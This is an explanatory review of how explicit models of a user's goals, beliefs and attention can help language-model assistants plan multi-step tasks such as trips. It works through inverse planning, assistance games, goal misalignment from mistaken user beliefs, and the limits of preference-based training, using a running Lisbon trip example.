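# Modelling users' reasoning to align language models with them in multi-step planning

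## What a model of the user contains when people plan with a language model

People use language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to plan trips, courses of study and changes to software. Their requests contain only part of what they want, believe and take for granted. Researchers in human-computer interaction and cognitive science have therefore built systems that keep a separate record of the person's goals, beliefs and reasoning, called a user model, and use it to steer the language model. A user model may be a probability distribution, a graph or a written profile.

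The missing part matters most in multi-step planning tasks, where the solution is a sequence of dependent steps and changing one decision can change later ones. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and picking the best. They note that N decisions with K options each give K to the power N sequences. A trip with ten decisions and five options for each has almost ten million versions. People cope by dropping unpromising branches early, and they may never type their reasons for dropping them.

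### A trip for six

The difficulty is visible in a small chain of reasoning from *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that draws a user's reasoning as an editable graph. In its example of a trip, group size limits the type of accommodation, which in turn shapes the budget. In an invented version, six friends want four days in Lisbon, and each can spend €500 once there. The organiser asks an assistant for a four-day trip for six, in a house, for €3,000 in all. A house at €500 a night costs €1,500 for three nights, or €250 each, which leaves each friend €250 for food, transport and tickets.

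Then two of the six drop out. The organiser types that they are now four.

A system that stores the request as a flat list changes "six" to "four" and leaves "house" and "€3,000" alone. Its new plan can satisfy every item on the list and still cost each person €750, which none of them has. A somewhat better system scales the total down to €2,000 but keeps the house, which leaves each friend €125 for everything else. A system that follows the change through both links would also consider whether four people still want a house. Two double rooms at €100 a night each would cost €600 and leave €350 a head. But perhaps the organiser chose the house so that everyone could cook together, and the friends would rather keep it and eat cheaply. The typed request does not include the organiser's reason for choosing a house. It also omits that the €3,000 was a sum of personal limits, that one friend cannot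 manage stairs, and that the organiser assumes the assistant checks live prices.

Designers of tests for planning systems have noticed the same structure. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) tests whether a system can revise a plan when constraints are added or change mid-conversation. In describing a benchmark of this kind, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) separates local constraints, such as food preferences, from global ones, such as the budget or the number of travellers. A change to a global constraint can affect the whole itinerary.

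A strong current model seems rarely to make the crude error of losing track of the head count. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 synthetic conversations in which needs and travel conditions changed from turn to turn. In the valid plans of the best overall model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, party size, budget and hotels all scored at least 0.95 out of 1. Requirements that called for concrete choices within the itinerary scored lower: 0.84 for restaurants, 0.82 for transport and 0.81 for attractions. In the conversations where the traveller's own needs kept changing, the model's score for preserving earlier requirements had fallen to 0.71 by the fourth turn. The high hotel score is less reassuring than it looks because it measures agreement with what the user has asked for, and in the Lisbon case the stated wish for a house is what should be questioned.

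### What the record may hold

A user model represents what the user believes, wants, assumes and attends to at a given moment of planning, and how these depend on one another. Nobody can observe this cognitive state directly. Kuperwajs and colleagues make this point about planning in general, and it is why psychologists mostly infer how people plan by fitting models to their choices. A user model is also an estimate and can be wrong.

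Interviews about travel planning bring up much of what such an estimate would have to cover. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. The travellers also tried Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner for about half an hour each, in the summer of 2024. Those tools are old, so the study is weak evidence about present systems, but its findings about people should stay valid for longer. The sample is too small to show how common a problem is.

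A model of the user starts with the user's goals, and the same fact about a user can be consistent with opposite goals. Two of the travellers were returning to cities they already knew. One wanted to revisit old places for the memories, and the other wanted to avoid everything she had already seen. A profile entry reading "has been there before" would not help a system distinguish these goals. Goals also appear during planning. One traveller saw a picture of red maple leaves while browsing for a trip to Japan and began to look for places where the autumn colour would still be out.

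Constraints are the conditions a plan must meet, and the literature uses "implicit" for two different kinds. In *ATLAS* (2025), which treats a trip as a formal constraint problem, implicit constraints come from common sense and physical reality. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), implicit preferences are those the user knows but the assistant cannot see unless it draws them out in conversation. A system can use general knowledge to work out that nobody can check in to a hotel before their plane lands, but it can learn only from the travellers that one of them cannot manage stairs.

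Some requests rest on false beliefs. One travel agent told Sun and colleagues about clients who want to visit the Maldives in four days, not realising how much of that time the flights would take. Another had clients who bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics and expected ordinary sightseeing. Agents question such requests, whereas the 2024 tools mostly accepted them. A user model that stores beliefs separately from goals lets a system correct a client's belief about the distance and still plan a beach holiday.

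The user also has beliefs about the system. If the Lisbon organiser assumes that the assistant has checked tonight's prices when it has not, there is a belief mismatch, which is a difference between what the user thinks the system knows or will do and what it actually knows or will do. One of the travellers picked her interests from Tripadvisor's keywords, then wondered what would happen if she thought of something else later: "do I need to start all over again?" To represent such doubts and assumptions, a system needs some theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends, because it has to estimate what the user believes about it.

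Dependencies link all these items. A dependency graph is a diagram of the user's considerations in which an arrow shows that one enables, limits or fixes another. In the Lisbon graph, an arrow runs from group size to accommodation type and another from accommodation type to the budget split. Sun and colleagues found such links wherever a booking fixed a time and a place. They also describe a traveller whose wish to watch the sunset in a park came to determine the order of his other activities, because the season fixed the hour. Some faults lie only in how the items combine. The same traveller had mentioned a general interest in museums and received an itinerary with four museum visits in three days. He objected to the number of visits, although each one matched the interest he had named.

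Finally, a user model may estimate how well the user understands the plan and how much effort following it takes (their mental load). One traveller said, "Sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Another did not know why the tool had chosen its places and started looking up each one. An organiser comparing eight houses while four friends send messages may approve a plan without having followed it, and a system that tracks only goals and constraints would treat the approval as agreement.

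### How preference training differs

Developers commonly fit language models to people without keeping a record of any individual. In preference-based alignment, people see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they like better. Developers usually use these choices to train a separate reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A language model can learn a good deal this way about what travellers tend to want, and developers can still add a user model afterwards. But the choices do not include people's reasons, and the people choosing have usually not tried to carry out the plans. They might well prefer an attractive itinerary built around the Lisbon house to a plain reply that asks whether four people still need a house. A plan is helpful if people reach the goal more accurately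 or faster with it, whether or not they like the look of it. Experiments are needed to show whether people's choices pick out the helpful plans.

### Inferring, showing and asking

Systems infer a user model silently, show it to the user for correction, or ask the user questions to fill it in.

Silent inference takes no effort from the user. Wang and colleagues point to General User Models, which infer a person's knowledge and preferences from what they do on a computer. Travel agents also infer preferences. One asks new clients about their most memorable trip, and when a client describes a dinner in Paris, she concludes that food matters to them. Inverse planning formalises this kind of inference by finding the goals and beliefs that would best explain a person's actions and words, but several explanations often fit. If the Lisbon organiser opens only listings with a ground-floor bedroom,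 the reason may be a friend's bad knee or a liking for gardens, and a wrong guess stays in the record, where nobody sees it.

If users can see the system's model of them, they can catch its wrong guesses. CogInstrument shows them the model as a graph. Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a display in which every constraint appears as an adjustable token that the traveller can mark as strict, negotiable or exploratory. The organiser might remove the arrow from "six people" to "house" because the kitchen was the real reason for choosing a house. Checking the model takes attention, and users can correct only what they recognise as wrong.

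The remaining way is for the system to ask clarifying questions about the user's goal or situation before it plans. Travel agents rely heavily on such questions. When a client says "hiking", one agent asks whether that means paved paths or dirt trails through the mountains. The intake forms that agents send out in advance work less well, since clients often leave them incomplete or ignore them. Language models also have trouble asking at the right time. In *Trip+*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy in choosing the right kind of response dropped to 0.77 at the turn where an ambiguous request called for a question. Even after the ambiguity was resolved, the model scored only 0.72 for carrying out the request, so Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to applying the clarified requirement to the itinerary.

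A system can mix these approaches. The agents in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) may revise the travel specification on their own, ask about preferences, or show one or two itineraries and request feedback, in any order. However, a user who rejects an itinerary does not necessarily reveal which assumption behind it was wrong. The paper tests the agents with a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and holds facts that the tested system must find out. In this case, a hidden profile determines every judgement, and the language model only puts it into words.

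### Planners that imitate people

A separate line of work borrows from human cognition to make the language model itself plan better. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, divided planning among modules inspired partly by neuroscience, which propose actions, check them against the rules and predict their results. With GPT-4, this design solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles as asking the model directly. Xie and Zou (2024), in *A Human-like Reasoning Framework for Multi-Phases Planning Task with Large Language Models*, built a travel planner that follows the stages people go through, writing an outline, gathering information and then making a detailed plan. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue for this style of design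 in general. The reported gains were measured on models that are now several generations old. More importantly, a planner can work in a human-like way without any information about the person it is planning for, so it could search Lisbon's houses without error for four people who no longer want a house.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied user models in several ways, and not all of their results bear on the same claim. Formal theory can establish what a system could infer about a planner who behaves as the theory assumes, but it cannot show that people behave that way. To find out whether the plans people prefer also help them, an experimenter has to record both people's choices and their performance on the same task. Experiments in which users see and edit a model of their own reasoning can show how they revise plans and whether they feel more in control, but can show whether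 the plans improved only if someone measures the plans as well.

Simulated users let experimenters run many conversations against a profile they know exactly, which no study of real people allows. Success in these tests shows that a system can elicit facts a designer specified, though the simulated user may be more orderly than a tired organiser. Comparisons with records of human thought and choice test whether a user model predicts real people, but a model could predict them well without improving their plans. Observing daily work can show whether people keep using a system, and for what, after researchers stop assigning tasks, although without a comparison group it is hard to tell what the user model contributed.

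## Formal models that infer a planner's goals and beliefs

Inverse planning uses probability to infer someone's goals from their actions, such as the Lisbon organiser's clicks on listings. The system starts with a list of goals the person might have, works out how someone with each goal would probably act, and raises the probability of the goals that make the observed actions likely.

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that a person has a certain goal and also takes certain actions equals P(goal) × P(actions | goal), where the bar means "given". It equally equals P(actions) × P(goal | actions). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(actions), which is the same whatever the goal, gives Bayes' rule:

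P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system computes the right-hand side for every goal on its list and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

P(goal) is the probability the system assigns to a goal before it observes any actions. Calculating P(actions | goal) requires a theory of how people choose, and much of this work assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually take the lowest-cost action towards their goal and that costlier mistakes are rarer. Under this assumption, a person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the money, time or effort needed to reach the goal if the person begins with that action. β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the lowest-cost action.

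Suppose the organiser is choosing between a ground-floor flat without a garden and a house with a garden and a steep staircase. Goal A is to spare a friend the stairs, and goal B is to sit outside in the evenings. Under goal A, the flat causes 2 units of trouble and the house causes 4. Under goal B, the flat causes 4 and the house 2. The assistant initially considers both goals equally likely, and the organiser picks the flat.

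If β is 1, a person with goal A picks the flat with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), which is 0.88, and a person with goal B does so with probability 0.12. The assistant's confidence in A rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. If β is 0.25, the two likelihoods are 0.62 and 0.38, and the assistant's confidence rises only to 0.62. The same click therefore leads to different levels of confidence depending on how rational the assistant takes the organiser to be, and this one click contains no information about the organiser's rationality.

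Further choices of this kind add evidence for A, by an amount that again depends on β. Each one multiplies the odds on A by about 7.4 at β = 1 and by about 1.6 at β = 0.25, so four choices by the less rational organiser provide as much evidence as one by the more rational organiser. A cautious system can assign probabilities to several values of β. If it considers 1 and 0.25 equally likely, it gives A a probability of 0.75 after the single choice.

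The calculation extends to beliefs if the system lists pairs of a goal and a belief, and computes the costs as a person with that belief would see them. If the organiser clicks on a third-floor flat, perhaps nobody in the group minds stairs, or perhaps somebody does and the organiser believes the building has a lift. The click may fit both pairs equally well, but only in the second case does the assistant urgently need to mention that there is no lift.

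### From written descriptions to a planning problem

To compute these costs, a system needs a model of the world the person is acting in. Researchers usually specified this model by hand or had the system learn it through resource-intensive exploration. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used a language model to build the world model from text. GPT-3.5, prompted with two or three examples, translated each sentence of a description into code. A program generated maps that fitted the code, and a conventional inverse planner then inferred which goals best explained the actions on those maps.

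The test items described a game show in which a player, Alice, walks an obstacle course towards one of three trophies. In one item, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door and the bronze is behind a red one. Each key opens only doors of its own colour. Alice picks up a red key, so she is probably after the bronze. In another item, the gold and silver are behind a green door, the bronze is again behind a red one, and each key opens only doors of a different colour. Alice picks up a red key, so she is probably after the gold or silver. A system that had only learned to associate red keys with red doors would get the second item wrong.

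Ying and colleagues wrote 18 such items and recruited 46 people, who rated how likely each trophy was to be the goal. The system's answers closely matched the human ratings and predicted them better than a language model alone did. GPT-4, the largest model tested alone, agreed moderately well with people, mainly on the simpler items. The researchers had excluded six participants who disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy on at least five of their seven items. This is a sensible check for inattention, but it may also have removed people who paid attention but read the scenes differently, which would make agreement slightly easier to reach.

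### An assistant that hears a request and watches the person act

People who plan with an assistant usually give it instructions as well as letting it watch. These instructions are often vague, and people expect the assistant to infer the rest from the situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, a system built for this case.

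CLIPS is an approximate way to play an assistance game, a formal model in which a person and an assistant work towards a goal that only the person knows, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Researchers have used such games to study value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, since a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In principle, one can solve the game for the best joint behaviour of both players, but this generally takes too much computation, and Tan and colleagues add that it may credit people with more strategic skill than they have. They instead fix a model of the person in advance, which leaves the assistant with the easier problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden.

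Most tests of CLIPS take place on a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one of the gems, makes some moves and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys.

1. For each gem, it computes a plan for both players, as though the person had already decided what each of them should do. It assumes noisily rational choices, with the formula given above, and allows for uncertainty about β.
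2. It models how the person would talk about that plan. At any step the person may speak. If so, the program runs the plan forward, keeps the salient actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and draws a few of them at random to form a command in a simple formal language.
3. A language model estimates how probable the person's actual words are, given that command. It works from a short list of commands paired with English sentences. This is the only place where the language model enters, and nobody asks it what the person wants.
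4. The system multiplies its prior confidence in each gem and plan by the probability of the person's moves and of the person's words. If only one of the red keys is useful for the gem the person is walking towards, the plans that use that key gain weight.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the plans still in play.

In step 4, CLIPS leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet acted could take its inaction as a sign that the person's goal needed no help.

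Averaging over goals in step 5 can lead to a different choice from acting on the most likely goal. In a hypothetical example, the blue gem has probability 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. Opening the left door leaves 4 steps to the blue gem and 12 to the green, a weighted average of 7.2. Opening the right door leaves 6 steps to either. An assistant that planned only for the blue gem would open the left door, but CLIPS would open the right. One of Tan and colleagues' puzzles has this structure. The person asks for "the red door" when there are two, and CLIPS picks the one that gives access to both candidate gems.

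Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles. They also showed 15 puzzles each to 100 people in the United States, who marked the gems the player was probably after and the best way to help. They compared CLIPS with two versions of itself, one given only the player's words and the other only the player's moves, as well as a system that took instructions literally and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

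| Doors, keys and gems | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing how to help | Correlation with people's goal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Literal instructions (efficient version) | – | 0.65 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Precision here is the share of the chosen ways of helping that were among the best. A typical rater's answers about goals correlated at 0.85 with the group average, so CLIPS was closer to the average than most individuals were. Another 25 problems were set in a simulated household. For example, someone might put three plates on a table and ask for "the forks and knives", and the assistant would have to infer that three of each were enough. In these problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared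 with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Across both settings, the comparison systems' plans were 26 to 68 per cent longer than those of CLIPS.

The most useful result is the gap between CLIPS and the versions of it that use only words or only actions, because it isolates the effect of combining the two. The GPT-4V scores are not informative about models two years newer. The plan lengths come from tests in which the assistant helped a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, so they show only how much the method helps when people behave that way. The human ratings do not depend on this assumption, but they come from onlookers judging small puzzles, not from people the system helped.

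The other obstacle is scale. CLIPS considered every possible goal and plan, which is feasible with four gems. A trip with ten decisions and nearly ten million possible versions would need a method that searches only the promising explanations, and someone would still have to specify the traveller's possible goals. CLIPS also cannot ask a question when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues suggest fixing this by having the assistant take into account, when it plans, the information its actions would bring.

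### When the stated goal is met and the true one is not

CLIPS models the person and the assistant as having the same picture of the world, but people's beliefs about an assistant are often wrong. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats this belief mismatch as a basic cause of badly stated goals. People choose their words to produce the behaviour they expect, and that expectation depends on what they believe the system can and will do.

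*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives an everyday example of a user's hidden goals. A user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. The paper then tests whether language models can find such hidden goals.

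Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a situation as the set of facts that are true in it, and a goal as the set of facts the user wants to be true at the end. Under their definition, a stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if the system has at least one plan whose final situation contains every fact in the stated goal but lacks some fact in the true one. The user stated only that the rent should be paid, but the true goal also included the payment going out at the end of the month and coming from the card. The request was misaligned because "Pay now from the current account" achieves the stated fact and misses the other two.

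The definition is so broad that almost every short request counts as misaligned, because a request only has to allow one bad plan, even one that no sensible assistant would choose. The definition also doesn't cover why the user omitted the facts. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider the user's false beliefs only in their method for recovering those facts.

The method uses a plan that the user believes the system could follow, even if it can't. The system simulates this plan in the world as the user imagines it and lists every fact that would be true at the end. The true goal must lie between the stated goal and this list. If the system can bring about everything on the list with a plan of its own, it does so without asking the user anything. In the rent case, the list might include a payment at the end of the month, a charge on the card and an untouched current account. If the chatbot has no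 access to the card, it has to find out which of these facts matter to the user. Perhaps the user only wants to avoid the overdraft, and a transfer after payday would do.

A question such as "Is that everything?" is unlikely to help here, because people leave out things they cannot imagine happening any other way. The system instead asks about single facts, such as whether the user would mind if the payment did not come from the card. It uses noisy rationality to estimate which facts are likely to be part of the goal. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's own example, a user asks a robot for tea and describes a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder to reach the good tea leaves. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb. Poor leaves are within easy reach, so the user probably has a reason for including the ladder. The system therefore gives more probability to any fact that would make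 the detour worthwhile, such as the quality of the tea, although it cannot rule out that the user wanted the ladder used for its own sake.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted part of each goal and removed some of the conditions and side effects of actions from the simulated user's model, so that the user overestimated what was possible. In 13 problems, the system found a safe plan without asking any questions. In the five block-stacking puzzles, it asked nearly every possible question, for example an average of 7.3 out of 8. In the worst case, a planetary rover problem, it averaged 29 questions out of 55.

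No people took part, and a program that knew the true goal answered every question correctly. A real user is unlikely to answer 29 questions. The method also requires the system to know in advance what the user believes about it, which may be the hardest part in practice. The work does show that a mistaken plan is informative, since a system that discards the ladder plan as impossible also loses the evidence about the tea.

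### Attention and understanding as hidden states

A user's goals for the rent probably stay the same throughout a conversation, but how well the user is following may change and is even harder to observe.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that explains task plans, such as a schedule for robots and a worker on a building site. COMPASS uses a partially observable Markov decision process to adapt each explanation to an estimate of the user's cognitive state, which may include understanding, attention and mental load. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. In a partially observable one, the system receives only imperfect signals about the state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and picks the action with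 the highest expected reward given those probabilities.

COMPASS bases the reward for each kind of explanation on how often past users of the same type, such as AI experts or people without technical knowledge, accepted it. If r is the estimated acceptance rate, the reward is 5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88. The factor κ is 1 if that kind of explanation suits the user's current state, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it does not.

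A system that acts only on the user's most likely state can choose a worse action than one that weighs all the possible states by their probabilities. In an invented example, short explanations have an acceptance rate of 0.6 and long ones 0.9. Short ones suit a tired reader and long ones an alert reader, and the system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user being tired. If it assumed the user was tired, it would send the short explanation, which would score 14.6 against 11.8 for the long one. Weighing both possibilities, it sends the long one, which scores 13.9 against 13.1 for the short one.

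That example involves a single decision, and COMPASS as built does little more planning than that. Its model draws the user's state once for each explanation, then chooses the level of detail, tone and format. None of these choices changes how tired the user is or tests whether the user has understood. A system could use the same mathematics to ask a quick check question before a long explanation, and the order of its actions would then matter.

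A language model then writes the explanation from a prompt containing these choices. Vázquez and colleagues demonstrated the adaptation in a single scripted scenario. When a run of rejections lowered the acceptance rate for paragraph explanations from about 0.77 to 0.38, COMPASS began giving AI experts step-by-step lists instead. When one expert's estimated attention fell at the end of a working day, COMPASS produced a short bulleted text. The attention estimate was scripted because COMPASS relies on an external predictor of attention, which would use signals such as eye movements or heart rate.

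Thirty-two people then rated explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, but this survey did not test the hidden-state model. Each person read an explanation, stated a preferred tone, level of detail and format, and received a second version written to match those preferences. For the building site, 40 of the 96 ratings rose, 26 stayed the same and 30 fell. The 13 non-experts and 15 AI experts raised more ratings than they lowered, while the four experts in finance and management raised three and lowered seven. Most participants said the second version helped them understand the plan better, but they were reading about the same plan for the second time, and no comparison group reread the original version.

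So people often did not prefer an explanation that followed their own instructions, which partly supports Vázquez and colleagues' view that stated preferences are an unreliable guide. Whether estimates of attention would do better is untested. In a separate check, five computer scientists guessed the intended audience of each explanation. They were right for 50 per cent of the explanations about the building site and 62 per cent of those about a farming task, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

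### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All these systems assume something about how people turn wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot learn this relationship from behaviour as well.

One formal model describes a person by two components. A reward function states how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner is the rule that turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of what the person wants. Even a perfect record of what the person would do in every situation therefore leaves all reward functions possible.

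Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, the usual remedy in science, does not help identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and merely behaves this way. Another is that at every moment the person wants to do exactly what they are doing, and always succeeds. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and plans so as to get the worst possible result by that standard. Reversing both the wants and the planning adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

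In the example of the flat and the house, suppose β is set to −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the option that is worse for them. The assistant's confidence that the group wants to avoid stairs then falls to 0.12 when the organiser chooses the flat. The click does not rule out this value of β, so the assistant rejects it based on separate knowledge that people do not tend to choose this way.

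The proof that every reward function fits the observed behaviour is complete, but the claims about simplicity depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with examples of how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what a shopper wants would have to include such details.

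The result also applies to preference comparisons, because choosing between two answers is a form of behaviour. Someone who picks the more attractive of two itineraries may want an attractive itinerary, or may want a workable trip but misjudge which itinerary would provide one.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference may still be possible. People regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not derive from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Designers can build such assumptions into a system. CLIPS, for example, assumes a cooperative speaker who tends to choose efficient plans.

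Assuming noisy rationality works well enough for random slips, which tend to cancel out, but badly for mistakes that always go the same way. A system with a wrong theory of the person does not become more doubtful as it sees more of these mistakes. Suppose the organiser keeps choosing ground-floor flats for a reason unconnected with stairs, such as a search filter left on by accident. At β = 1, three such choices raise the assistant's confidence in goal A to 0.998.

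Some researchers have modelled particular biases and inferred them together with a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues on short-sighted planning and on the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. They also cite an attempt to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to a person's systematic errors. Language models tend to overrate how rational people are, so assumptions about people drawn from them may be unreliable.

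### Modelling how far people look ahead

Psychology offers more specific assumptions. The studies that Kuperwajs and colleagues review describe in some detail how people's planning falls short of the ideal. People drop unpromising branches, but they also take other shortcuts. In one task, people traced the most rewarding path through a moving field of disks, and they preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often rather than calculate less precisely. In the plan-until-habit model, a person simulates a few steps and then relies on habit to estimate the value of what follows.

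A limit on how far a planner looks ahead can reverse what an action implies about their goal. In an invented example, the organiser books an €80 flight that lands after midnight, when the only way into town is a €60 taxi. A daytime flight would have cost €110, plus €10 for the train. The assistant has to infer whether the organiser is trying to save money or is indifferent to price and equally likely to pick either flight. It sets β to 0.05 per euro and initially gives both possibilities equal probability. If it assumes that the organiser compared the full costs, €140 against €120, the probability that the goal is to save money falls to 0.35. If it assumes that the organiser compared only the fares, the probability rises to 0.62. Under the first assumption, the assistant might stop looking for cheap options, while under the second, the helpful reply is to mention the taxi.

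The most detailed model of this kind describes how people play 4-in-a-row, a board game with about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions. The model scores positions by simple features, searches ahead along the most promising moves, drops poor branches and sometimes leaves out a feature to mimic inattention. Researchers can fit it to one person's moves, and these fits show that experts look further ahead and overlook fewer features. Chess still has no model of the steps by which people plan, despite data from millions of online games.

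Researchers can use these models to infer how people plan from their behaviour because the goal, to win or to earn money, is already known and can be held fixed. Using such a model for trip planning assumes that people look ahead roughly as they do in games. Kuperwajs and colleagues list it as an open question whether laboratory findings hold in less constrained settings.

Even when a person's goal is known, it can be unclear how they chose their actions. In a widely used laboratory task, people make two choices in a row to earn money, and their pattern of choices was supposed to show whether they plan ahead or repeat what was rewarded before. Some researchers have since argued that sophisticated habits can look like planning. Others have argued that people who seem to act from habit may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works. Mistaken beliefs and limited planning can produce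 similar choices, and a user model has to distinguish them in a conversation using far fewer observations than these experiments provide.

### Asking, and trusting the answer

If asked, the organiser could settle the taxi question in one sentence. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method relies on such questions whenever simulation leaves more than one possible goal that matters. Vázquez and colleagues, however, argue that asking for preferences burdens people and that the answers vary with the context, so COMPASS treats feedback as optional and infers the preferences that users don't state.

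Asking users still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan's system put its questions to a program designed to always answer correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A system that relies on a user's answers assumes that people know what they want and report it faithfully. This is usually safe for a fact, such as whether a friend can climb stairs. It is riskier for a question such as how much the group would give up to keep the house, because the organiser may have no settled answer or may be answering for friends whom nobody has consulted.

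## Preference comparisons tested against plans that help

Comparing two answers takes less effort than explaining what one wants. The Lisbon organiser could read two itineraries and pick one without saying how much the group would give up to keep the house, or even knowing. Developers who use preference-based alignment collect many such choices and usually fit a reward model to them with this formula:

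P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The score r(A) stands for how much people would like answer A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula predicts that people choose A over B with probability 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.88 if A scores 2 points more than B, and 0.98 if A scores 4 points more.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the language model itself.

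### The theory of the user inside the formula

The formula applies the rule for noisily rational choice from inverse planning to two options. Under that rule, a person picks A with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives σ(r(A) − r(B)). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where β is the rationality parameter. Leaving β out only changes the scale of the scores.

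Preference training already uses a very simple model of the user. It assumes that each judge knows which answer is better for them and reports it with random errors, which cancel out over many judges. If itinerary A would serve travellers better than B by 1 point, one person picks A with probability 0.73, and the majority of a hundred people will almost certainly pick it.

Now suppose that B has an attractive layout, which adds 2 points to its appeal but doesn't improve the trip. Each person picks A with probability σ(1 − 2), or 0.27. Most of a hundred people will almost certainly pick B, and the reward model learns that B is better by 1 point. Further comparisons only make the wrong estimate more precise, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the error can't be detected from the choices alone.

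### Two organisers and one cheap hotel

Even an unbiased choice does not show why it was made. In an invented example, two organisers each plan two nights away for six members of their club, and each has a room budget of €1,200. A plain hotel charges €60 per person per night, or €720 in total. A fancier one charges €110, or €1,320. Both organisers pick the plain hotel, the first because the fancier one is over budget and the second because she dislikes luxury.

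The comparison data show both organisers choosing the plain hotel. If both groups shrink to four, the smarter hotel costs €880. The first organiser can now afford it and would probably want it, while the second still wants the plain one. A reward model trained on many groups could learn that groups of four choose the smarter hotel more often than groups of six do. If half of all organisers resemble the first and half the second, it will give the two hotels about equal scores for a group of four, which is accurate for the population but wrong for both organisers. A user model could link group size to budget and budget to hotel choice for the first organiser, and record for the second a dislike of luxury that does not depend on group size.

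Defenders of preference training can reasonably reply that a reward model scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it, so the score can depend on anything in that conversation. If the first organiser has mentioned the €1,200 limit, and the training data include enough such conversations, the reward model can learn that the smarter hotel becomes the better answer once two people drop out. Preference training is then limited by what the conversation reveals.

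A user model needs the same evidence and cannot store a reason that nobody has given. But it has a separate entry for the reason, so a system can detect that the entry is empty and ask a clarifying question. Preference training could also encourage such questions if the people comparing answers prefer a question to a finished itinerary.

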